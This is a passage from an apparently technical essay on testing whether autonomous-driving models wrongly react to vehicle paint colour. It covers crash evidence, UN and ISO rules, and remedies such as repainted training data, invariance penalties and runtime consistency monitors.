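Mozumder and colleagues call a property irrelevant if it has no bearing on the precondition of a written rule. The rule against accelerating within ten metres depends on distance, direction and lane, so paint and body type may vary. This test is easy to apply, but it covers only one rule at a time. A truck hides the road beyond it, so a careful driver might leave a longer gap behind a truck than behind a hatchback. A model that did the same would be reacting to an "irrelevant" property and driving better because of it. *SEFAR* counts only broken rules, so it would not penalise that model.

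A tester can also call a property irrelevant on the ground that a competent driver would act the same way whatever its value. This criterion covers situations for which nobody has written a rule, but the tester has to decide which drivers count as competent.

A property is irrelevant on causal grounds if changing it, with everything else fixed, would not change which actions are safe. This is probably closest to what most people mean by "irrelevant". Repainting the hatchback leaves its speed, weight and brakes as they were, so the same accelerations remain safe. But paint can have small effects through other road users. Someone might fail to notice a dark car at dusk and pull out in front of it, forcing it to brake.

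Machine-learning researchers seldom call a correlation spurious on the grounds that it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, classified 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. Some papers gave more than one reason.

| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 (44%) |
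| It is not relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| It causes harm | 80 (28%) |
| A human would not use it | 53 (18%) |
| It is not causal | 12 (4%) |

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but it can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. The tides therefore predict the brightness, although changing them would not change it.

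The brown paint of a parcel company's vans is a similar case. It does not cause their frequent stops, but a careful driver might still use it to anticipate one. Whether a model should do the same depends on the reason for counting such a dependence as a fault. The link between colour and stopping holds on new data as long as the company keeps its colour and the model drives where the company operates. Relying on that link does harm if the model also brakes sharply behind brown family cars.

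Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely state the expectations behind these judgements, such as which new data a correlation should hold for. A tester who reports that a model "wrongly" reacts to paint should therefore say why the reaction is wrong.

### School buses and police cars

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing to let children on or off. The yellow paint helps them recognise the bus from a distance. If a tester repaints the bus blue but leaves its lights and stop sign alone, the model should still stop, because children are still getting off. A competent driver would stop too, though perhaps after taking longer to recognise it. A model that drove past would be relying too heavily on yellow.

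Reacting to the opposite edit is less serious. If the tester paints an ordinary coach yellow, no special rule applies, but it is not unreasonable for a model to slow down until it can tell what the vehicle is.

Police cars make it harder to judge a model by comparing it with human drivers. Other drivers have to respond to a police car's emergency lights, whatever colour the car is. With its lights off, a police car is an ordinary vehicle, but many drivers still slow down when they see one. Recorded driving probably contains this habit, so a model that copies human drivers could change its speed when a tester removes the police markings.

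That would be normal human behaviour but not necessarily good driving. The draft UN rules on automated driving set a higher standard, that of a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A careful driver already keeps to the speed limit and has no reason to slow down for the markings.

### The white trailer in Florida

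Yellow paint on a bus and markings on a police car show that special rules may apply to the vehicle. Paint can also make any vehicle hard to see, and people often cite a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 as an example. A truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S that was using Autopilot, which at the time combined adaptive cruise control with lane keeping. The car went under the trailer at 74 miles per hour without braking, killing its driver.

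The explanation involving paint came from Tesla, which said that neither the driver nor Autopilot saw the trailer's white side against a bright sky (Senate Commerce Committee, *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology*). In a longer quotation in Shelley (2016), *Death in Tesla using autopilot function*, Tesla also mentioned the trailer's height and its position across the road.

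The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, gave a different reason. Its report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) concludes that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system did not identify this one. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had asked other companies about their automatic emergency braking, and none said it had designed its systems up to model year 2016 to brake for crossing vehicles. When NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles.

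A witness told investigators that sun glare was not a problem, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by allowing the car driver to stop paying attention for long periods. The statement of probable cause does not mention the paint or the sky.

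The system might therefore have missed a trailer of any colour. The investigation does not prove that the white paint had no effect, and nobody could test this by changing the trailer's colour in the recording, because the images recovered from the car's camera did not show the crash. After a similar crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, Tesla provided forward-facing video, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Someone could conceivably run such a test with that video and the original software.

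If white paint hid a trailer from a driving model, that would be a serious perception error, because the trailer is equally solid whatever its colour. To test for this error, researchers would vary the contrast between the vehicle and its background and record the distance at which the model first responds. To test whether the model correctly identifies a vehicle from its paint, they would change the markings while the vehicle is in clear view and check which rule the model follows.

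Poor visibility can also justify a change in output. In fog, a model may keep a longer gap behind a grey car than behind a yellow one because its estimate of the grey car's position is less certain. This justification does not apply to a green hatchback eight metres ahead in daylight, because the car is clearly visible.

### Using human perception as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, propose that perception software should cope with any change to an image that would not alter what a person perceives. Their method has three steps:

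1. Use research on human vision to choose a kind of change that people tolerate, such as visual noise.
2. Define the change mathematically, for example as random noise with a given variance.
3. Increase the change until a measure of image quality, based on human vision, indicates that people would notice it or could no longer recognise the object. The software has to cope with everything below that limit.

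The tester must also specify which outputs should stay the same. If a car moves to the left in the picture, the box that an object detector draws around it should move too, but the label "car" should not change.

Hu and colleagues used the method to test YOLO v4, a widely used object detector, on one street photograph. Noise was invisible up to a variance of 0.067, according to the quality measure. Noise with a variance of only 0.001 made YOLO label a sign as a traffic light and detect a car that it had missed in the original. The method counts both changes as failures, although finding a real car is an improvement.

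This method does not yet work for paint. A person can easily see that a white car has turned green, so a measure of visible change would be large, although the driver's correct action is the same. Hu and colleagues accept that some visible changes should make no difference, but say that each kind needs its own argument. They leave to future work changes that they cannot define as a mathematical transformation, such as changing a pedestrian's clothes, and repainting a car is much the same problem. A hue shift is easy to define mathematically, but someone still has to establish that drivers respond the same way to both colours. The most direct way would be to compare how people brake behind each car in a simulator.

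### Does colour affect human crash risk?

If drivers crash into cars of some colours more often than others, human performance as a standard also depends on colour. Newstead and D'Elia (2007), in *An Investigation into the Relationship between Vehicle Colour and Crash Risk*, looked for such an effect in police records covering about 855,000 drivers in two Australian states.

The study had no data on how far each car had travelled, so it compared two kinds of crash. Visibility could play a part in the first kind, where a car hits another moving vehicle or a pedestrian. It should matter little in the second, where a car runs off the road or hits a parked vehicle. Suppose white cars have 200 crashes of the first kind for every 100 of the second, and green cars have 208. The relative risk for green cars is then 208/200, or 1.04.

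That figure is for green cars, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.005 to 1.08. Silver and grey cars had a relative risk of 1.10, red cars 1.08 and blue cars 1.05. Black cars had a relative risk of 1.47 at dawn and dusk, though the interval was wide (1.07 to 2.03). No colour was significantly safer than white.

The method assumes that cars of every colour are driven in a similar mix of places. If silver cars spent more time in cities than white ones, they would hit other vehicles more often for every crash in which they ran off the road, and silver would appear more dangerous even if it were just as easy to see. Newstead and D'Elia excluded taxis and commercial vehicles for this reason, but private cars could differ in the same way.

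The results for black cars are also hard to explain by visibility alone. Their risk relative to white cars was 1.63 for injury crashes in Victoria and 1.32 for injury crashes in Western Australia, but 0.89 for all reported crashes in Western Australia. Newstead and D'Elia suggest that colour affects how severe a crash is as well as whether it happens. However, black cars made up only 1.2 per cent of the vehicles, and their buyers may differ from other buyers.

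Earlier studies disagreed too. Furness and colleagues (2003) found that silver cars were 50 per cent less likely than white ones to be in a crash causing serious injury, but Newstead and D'Elia criticise that study for not matching cars by type. They also cite Solomon and King (1995), who found that lime-yellow and white fire engines were safer than red ones. If that is right, red is not the easiest colour to see on a fire engine, even though many people recognise fire engines by it.

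Evidence on daytime running lights makes it more plausible that a car's visibility affects its crash risk. Monash University's *MUARC research highlights the potential safety benefits of mandating Daytime Running Lights* reports that these lights reduce a car's involvement in multi-vehicle crashes outside night-time by 8.8 per cent, and by more at dawn and dusk. The 8.8 per cent reduction is similar in size to the difference between white and silver cars.

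Human drivers may therefore be slightly worse at noticing some colours, and not only in poor light, since Newstead and D'Elia found that the link between colour and crash risk was strongest overall in daylight. If a driving model only had to match human drivers, it could have the same weakness. But this does not excuse a model that accelerates towards a green car in plain view, because the crash figures are not evidence that people do that. A weakness of human eyesight is also a poor reason to accept the same weakness in a camera system if its developers can remove it.

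### How far does a steering error move the car?

An error of "one degree" can be dangerous or barely noticeable, depending on whether it refers to the front wheels or the steering wheel. A simple model of a car treats the two front wheels as one. If the car has speed v and wheelbase L (the distance between the front and rear axles), and the front wheels turn by an angle δ, its sideways acceleration is

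a = v² tan δ / L

If the car was driving straight, it moves sideways by about ½at² in t seconds. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, one degree at the front wheels gives

a = 400 × 0.01746 / 2.8 ≈ 2.5 metres per second squared

and moves the car about 1.25 metres in one second. If the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for every degree at the front wheels, one degree at the steering wheel moves the car only about 8 centimetres.

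| How long the error lasts | 1° at the front wheels | 1° at the steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1 cm | less than 1 mm |
| 1 second | 1.25 m | 8 cm |
| 2 seconds | 5 m | 33 cm |

These figures ignore tyre slip and assume that nothing corrects the error. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. It would reach the line after 0.8 seconds if the error is at the front wheels, and after 3.2 seconds if it is at the steering wheel.

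Speed matters more than the table shows, because the formula squares it. At 5 metres per second, the one-degree error at the front wheels moves the car only 8 centimetres sideways in the first second. A fixed limit in degrees, like the one Yousefizadeh and colleagues used for steering, therefore allows much more sideways movement in fast traffic than in slow traffic.

### Errors that last as long as the car stays ahead

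A passing reflection might disturb the steering for a tenth of a second. If the front wheels were off by one degree for that long, the car would then point 0.7 degrees to one side and drift by 25 centimetres per second until the model corrected it. Later disturbances could push it the other way. But paint stays the same from frame to frame, so if green paint makes the model steer left, it may keep doing so for as long as the green car is ahead, which could be many minutes on a motorway.

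The car would not necessarily leave the lane, because the model can detect the drift and steer back. Suppose the model turns the steering wheel back by five degrees for every metre the car is off centre. A constant error of one degree then holds the car about 20 centimetres to one side, where the error and the correction cancel out.

Similarly, an uncorrected extra acceleration of 0.3 metres per second squared would close an eight-metre gap in 7.3 seconds, and the cars would touch at a difference in speed of about 8 km/h. If the model reduced its acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared for every metre of gap it lost, it would settle three metres closer. At 10 metres per second, its time gap to the car ahead would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 seconds. The cars would not touch, but the model would have less time to react if the green car braked hard.

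The risk also depends on how common the colour is. In the crash data of Newstead and D'Elia, 13.5 per cent of the vehicles were blue. If a road had the same share of blue cars and 3 per cent of its cars were green, a model that failed behind 40 per cent of green cars and 11 per cent of blue ones would fail behind more blue cars than green ones, because it would meet more of them.

### What standards and UN rules require

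ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's design cannot cope with a situation, even though nothing has broken. Manufacturers are supposed to look for such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. A model's dependence on paint colour would be such a weakness, and a green car close ahead could trigger it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it. Both documents describe how to organise safety work, but neither sets a limit for reactions to colour.

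The UN rules are newer. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of two parallel texts because countries belong to different international agreements on vehicles. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the working party's secretary expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, so as of early December 2026 they are not yet in force.

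These rules cover systems that do all the driving. For systems that assist a human driver, the UN adopted separate rules in February 2024, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*.

The UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describe rules for automated driving that place less weight on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers have to support it with simulations, track tests and road tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

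A repainting test could form part of that evidence. An assessor could ask how the manufacturer knows its model responds safely to vehicles of every common colour, and the manufacturer could answer with paired edits and closed-loop runs. Monitoring after sale would be less likely to reveal an effect of paint unless the manufacturer recorded the colour of the car ahead along with the model's braking and steering.

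### Should a harmless reaction to colour count as a fault?

If a model turns the steering wheel by a fifth of a degree whenever the car ahead is green, the correction described above would leave its own car four centimetres off centre, which no passenger would notice.

The dependence may still deserve to be taken seriously, because training has taught the model to respond to something that should not affect steering and may have taught it to respond to other such properties that nobody has tested. Using image distortions raised PilotNet's scores in the simulator but made its driving on real roads less stable. If a model steers oddly behind green cars because it partly confuses them with green traffic lights, the same confusion might make it drive through a red light next to a green shop sign.

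The argument against treating such a dependence as a fault is that large networks react slightly to almost everything, and testers have limited time. Investigating a four-centimetre offset takes time away from testing with stationary obstacles, which Alpamayo-1.5's planned paths often hit in simulation. The engineering body SAE took a similar view of risk in a proposal for the guidance on the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposed wording would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one.

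That is a sensible test for whether a car is safe enough to sell, but developers also need to decide what to investigate, and a harmless reaction can be a useful clue. The clue is stronger if the reaction is in the same direction in most scenes and clearly exceeds the effect of null edits. Developers can start with easy checks, first counting the green cars in the training data and then placing green objects near red traffic lights in a few hundred images. If the model still plans to stop, they can reasonably ignore the four centimetres and work on something more dangerous.

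## What reduces the dependence, and at what cost?

The most direct way to stop a driving model reacting differently to green cars is to train it on cars of every colour doing the same things. Nobody appears to have published a driving experiment that tests this, and Mozumder and colleagues do not report trying to repair the network they tested. The evidence for this remedy and the others comes from related problems, such as changes in the weather.

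### Repainting the training data

In a simulator, developers can pick each vehicle's colour at random, regardless of its type or what it is about to do. This breaks any accidental link between colour and action and adds colours that the data lacked.

For real recordings, developers can add copies of each scene, changing the lead vehicle's colour but keeping the driver's action the same. If they keep the originals, the copies weaken the link between colour and action but don't remove it. In the earlier worked example, where colour agreed with the correct action 80 per cent of the time, repainting the lead vehicle moved the model's output by 0.73. Adding one randomly coloured copy of every image would reduce that to 0.31, and adding ten would reduce it to 0.05.

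The repaired model will look worse on recordings like the original ones, where colour still helps to predict the action. It does better only where colour no longer predicts the action in the same way.

*CLAP* (2026) edits real driving scenes in a similar way, but changes the weather or the time of day. It uses an image editor to add rain to scenes from NAVSIM, a collection of driving recordings used to test planners, and keeps the original path as the correct answer. Keeping the path is doubtful for rain, because a careful driver slows down on a wet road, but it would be safer for a change of paint. For dusk scenes, *CLAP* instructs the editor to keep every vehicle's colour, so those images would not teach a model to ignore paint.

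Models trained on edited images often learn to detect the edits, which is partly why Tampuu and colleagues left their training images unaltered. If an image editor leaves a faint texture on every car it repaints, a network could learn to ignore colour only when that texture is present. It would then pass a test made with the same editor but still react to real green paint. *CLAP* and *SEFAR* both use versions of one editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, so a model trained on images from one should not be tested only on images from the other. Adding null edits to the training data would also help, because the texture would then appear on cars that kept their colour.

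Training on altered data can also weaken a shortcut without removing it. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner in CARLA to copy a rule-based expert. The expert pulled out to pass an obstacle only when the road was clear, so the planner learned to treat its own car's angle as a sign that nothing was coming. The training data included copies in which the car was slightly shifted and turned, which reduced this effect. But in four scenes with oncoming traffic, the planned speed still jumped once the researchers turned the car by about 10 to 15 degrees.

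### Why not shift the colours of the whole image?

Shifting the hue of the whole image is easier than recolouring only the car, because it doesn't require locating the car first. But it also changes the colour of traffic lights and brake lights. Red is at 0 degrees on the colour wheel and green is at 120, so a shift of 120 degrees turns a red traffic light green while the recorded action is still to stop. The opposite shift turns a green light red while the driver accelerates. With enough such images, the network learns to ignore the colour of traffic lights. It may also stop responding to brake lights, which these shifts turn green or blue.

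A 15-degree hue shift would keep the lights recognisable but leave a blue car roughly blue. A hue shift of any size barely changes white, grey and black cars, so the training images would never include a green version of the white hatchback. Repainting only the bodywork avoids both problems but takes more work.

After any repair, developers should check that the model still obeys traffic lights. The paired edits of Gagvani and colleagues would suit this check, because a vision-language model picks each edit from a fixed list that includes turning red lights green and green lights red. If the planner stopped for the edited red lights before the repair but drives through them afterwards, the repair has also removed a response the planner needs.

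### A penalty for changing the output

Developers can also change the objective, the quantity that training minimises. With y for the recorded action, the new loss is

E[(N(x) − y)²] + β E[(N(x) − N(D(x, f)))²]

where E is the average over the training images. The first term is the usual error. The second is an invariance penalty, which grows when repainting the car changes the output, and β sets its weight. The penalty doesn't use y, so developers can also apply it to images without a recorded action. A model that outputs both steering and acceleration needs a separate weight for each, because their scales differ.

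If β is zero, this is ordinary training. If β is very large, the network can reduce the loss by giving the same output for every image, whatever the car ahead is doing, because the penalty is then zero.

Imperfect edits make this worse. Suppose that in the worked example each repainting also smudges the car's outline, which disturbs the model's view of the traffic by a random amount with variance 0.1. The penalty now discourages the model from using the traffic as well as the colour. Solving for the best weights gives:

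| β | Weight on traffic | Weight on colour | Change in output after repainting alone | Error where colour predicts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.08 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 | 0.85 |

A β of 1 removes most of the reaction to colour and improves the driving. At a β of 100, the model has almost stopped responding to traffic, and its error approaches 1, the error of a model that always outputs zero. To choose β, developers can measure the error on scenes where colour and action are unrelated, and check that the model still slows down when the car ahead moves closer.

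The best driving evidence for such a penalty comes from Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. Their model learns from rewards instead of copying a driver. The penalty is the difference between the model's action probabilities for an original image and for an altered one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They trained the model on a CARLA motorway at noon in clear weather and tested it in five other conditions, with ten drives per condition for each of three training runs. It covered an average distance of 352 without a collision, against 208 for the next best method.

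That gain does not come from the penalty alone, because the method has two other parts. Sun and colleagues measured the parts separately only on simulated tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. In the tests with altered colours, training the model's estimates of future reward on both versions of each image raised the score to 97 per cent above the baseline, and adding the penalty raised it to 112 per cent above. The driving tests changed the weather and light but not the colours of the cars.

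They also prove that the reward a model loses on altered images is at most C times the largest divergence, where C = 2εγ/(1 − γ)². Here γ is the weight on future rewards, and ε is the largest difference in value between any single action and the model's average choice. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, C is 19,800 times ε, so the bound is of little use unless the divergence is tiny. A model that ignores the road completely also satisfies the bound, because it loses no reward when the image changes.

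Penalties that do not use paired edits are riskier. A common one adds up the squares of the model's weights. In the worked example, a penalty of strength 1 would lower the weight on colour from 0.37 to 0.21, but also the weight on traffic from 0.39 to 0.29. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that, in linear models, penalising squares shrinks shortcuts but can also suppress real causes that nobody has labelled as such. Penalising absolute values can be worse, because if a shortcut and a real cause always occur together, the model may keep the shortcut and drop the cause.

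Hong and colleagues find that a penalty works well if its strength for each feature reflects an accurate estimate of that feature's causal effect. For paint, developers can reasonably assume that effect is zero, and a paired edit lets them apply the penalty to paint alone.

### Planners that never receive colour

*PlanT 2.0* deliberately excludes vehicle colour from its planner's input. The planner receives a coarse map of the road and a list of objects, each with a box, a speed and a class such as vehicle, pedestrian or emergency vehicle. Traffic lights and stop signs appear as boxes at the line where the car should stop. Repainting the vehicle ahead therefore can't change the planner's output.

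On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, this planner scored 92.4, while the best sensor-based model in the comparison scored 86.8. The comparison is uneven because the simulator gave the planner exact positions and speeds that a real car would have to estimate. Still, the result shows that a planner can drive these routes well without colour information if something else has found the objects and read the traffic lights.

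The planner also has no information about anything missing from the list. On some rural roads where oncoming cars strayed into its lane, it repeatedly hit the roadside fence because the list didn't include fences. Adding more objects takes a lot more computation, since the amount grows with the square of their number. The list doesn't include brake lights either, so the planner can react to braking only once the other car's speed has dropped. Gerstenecker and colleagues had to give emergency vehicles their own class because the planner's input doesn't include their markings. On a real car, a detector would have to assign that class, probably using colour.

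Colour can therefore still affect the driving through the detector, which might judge a green hatchback to be further away than a white one at the same distance. To check for this, developers would need to run the same paired edits through the detector and compare the positions, speeds and classes it reports.

Removing colour also does not prevent other shortcuts. The planner in *PlanT 2.0* had learned to react to the cones behind a construction sign and ignore the sign itself. When the researchers removed the cones, it no longer steered around the obstacle. When they moved the whole obstacle to the opposite lane, it still swerved as if the obstacle were in its own lane.

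### Sensors that do not record colour

A lidar can produce an image without visible colour. The one on Tampuu and colleagues' Lexus recorded distance, the strength of the reflected laser light, and background infrared light. In November, the lidar models drove about 4,000 metres between interventions, similar to the best camera model in May. They did almost as well at night, but on snow they drove only 226 to 425 metres between interventions. The camera models steered off the road immediately at night and on snow, although their red and blue channels were still swapped in those tests.

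Lidar was good enough for following a rally road, but the experiment did not test driving in traffic. Lidar also can't tell a red light from a green one, so a car in a city would still need a camera or some other way to detect the signal.

Paint somewhat affects lidar, because different paints reflect different amounts of infrared light. Repainting a car could change the values in the reflection channel, and a network could learn a shortcut from them. Using only the distance channel would remove most of this problem, though very dark paint may reflect too little light for a reading at long range.

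### Comparing outputs while driving

A car can also check its driving network on the road. The monitor that Ayerdi and colleagues built alters each camera image, runs the network again on the altered image, and raises an alarm if the two outputs differ too much. The car could then slow down, stop or hand over to a person.

None of their five alterations repaints a vehicle. The closest sets the colour saturation of every pixel to 50 on a scale of 0 to 255. This keeps the hue, so a vivid green car becomes pale green rather than white. The most sensitive check on their rover mirrors the image and tests whether the steering reverses.

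The checks were tested on a small rover that followed coloured tape indoors at up to 0.4 metres per second, and on a simulated car driven by an early NVIDIA steering network. Each figure is the share of runs or episodes with an alarm, and ranges show the results across the rover's two circuits.

| Situation | Rover, saturation check | Rover, mirror check | Simulated car, saturation check | Simulated car, mirror check |
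|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly trained network leaves the road | 77% | 100% | 88% | 43% |
| Altered images or bad weather make the network leave the road | 4–6% | 35–65% | 17% | 54% |
| Normal driving (false alarms) | 0% | 0–10% | 20% | 20% |

The saturation check detected badly trained networks well, which is encouraging because a dependence on paint colour is also a fault in the network. But those networks had faults such as mislabelled training data and were driving off the track, a much more obvious failure than accelerating slightly behind a green car.

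The rover's saturation check gave no false alarms in 65 laps, but that was only about 32 minutes of driving, so the true rate could still be as high as five or six an hour. With slightly faulty networks that still kept the rover on the track, the mirror check raised an alarm on up to 53 per cent of laps.

Each check roughly doubles the network's computation. On the rover, all but one of the checks took less than the 0.1 seconds between frames. Recolouring only the lead vehicle would take longer, since the hue-shift method of Woodlief and colleagues takes about 0.1 seconds even when the car's outline is already available. Running a model with 34 billion parameters a second time on every frame would require much more computation.

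An alarm also doesn't show which output is right. If the model would accelerate behind the green car but not behind its recoloured copy, the driving system could always use the lower acceleration. That would stop it speeding up towards the green car, but a badly edited copy could make it brake for no reason.

### Testing what the repair left out

A model trained to ignore colour may rely more on another shortcut. The worked example shows this with a third input, the body type of the vehicle ahead, which also agrees with the correct action 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary training gives colour and body type a weight of 0.30 each. Randomising the colours then reduces the weight on colour to zero but raises the weight on body type to 0.37. The model passes every repainting test, but it reacts more strongly than before when a truck replaces a saloon.

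The experimental evidence that reducing a network's reliance on one irrelevant cue can increase its reliance on another comes from image classification. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a set of images for training and testing networks to tell city cars, such as saloons, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In the training images, 95 per cent of the vehicles have a background that matches their class, and 95 per cent have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for city cars or a cow for country vehicles. Several methods that reduced reliance on one of these cues increased reliance on the other.

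A similar problem occurs in ImageNet, where many photographs of cardboard boxes carry a watermark. Adding a watermark to test images raised a standard network's accuracy on boxes by 40 percentage points. It raised accuracy on boxes by 52 points for a network trained on images with altered textures, a common way to reduce reliance on texture. Over all classes, however, the watermark lowered that network's accuracy by 17 points, compared with 27 for the standard network.

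Developers should therefore keep some colours out of the repair and use them only for testing. Teal would be a good choice for *SEFAR*'s network, because the search found it but the expert had not listed it. If the repaired model ignores green and blue but still reacts to teal, it has learned to ignore only particular colours rather than colour in general. The tests should also cover body type, livery and background, using the same scenes before and after the repair, so that developers can see whether the model has come to depend more on any of these.

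Some of these tests should change two properties at once. Mozumder and colleagues tested whether a network obeyed the rule against steering left from the leftmost lane. It failed on 29.1 per cent of images when they changed the lighting, 26.7 per cent when they changed the traffic-light pole, and 51.3 per cent when they changed both. A model that passes with a green car at noon and a white truck at dusk could still fail with a green truck at dusk.
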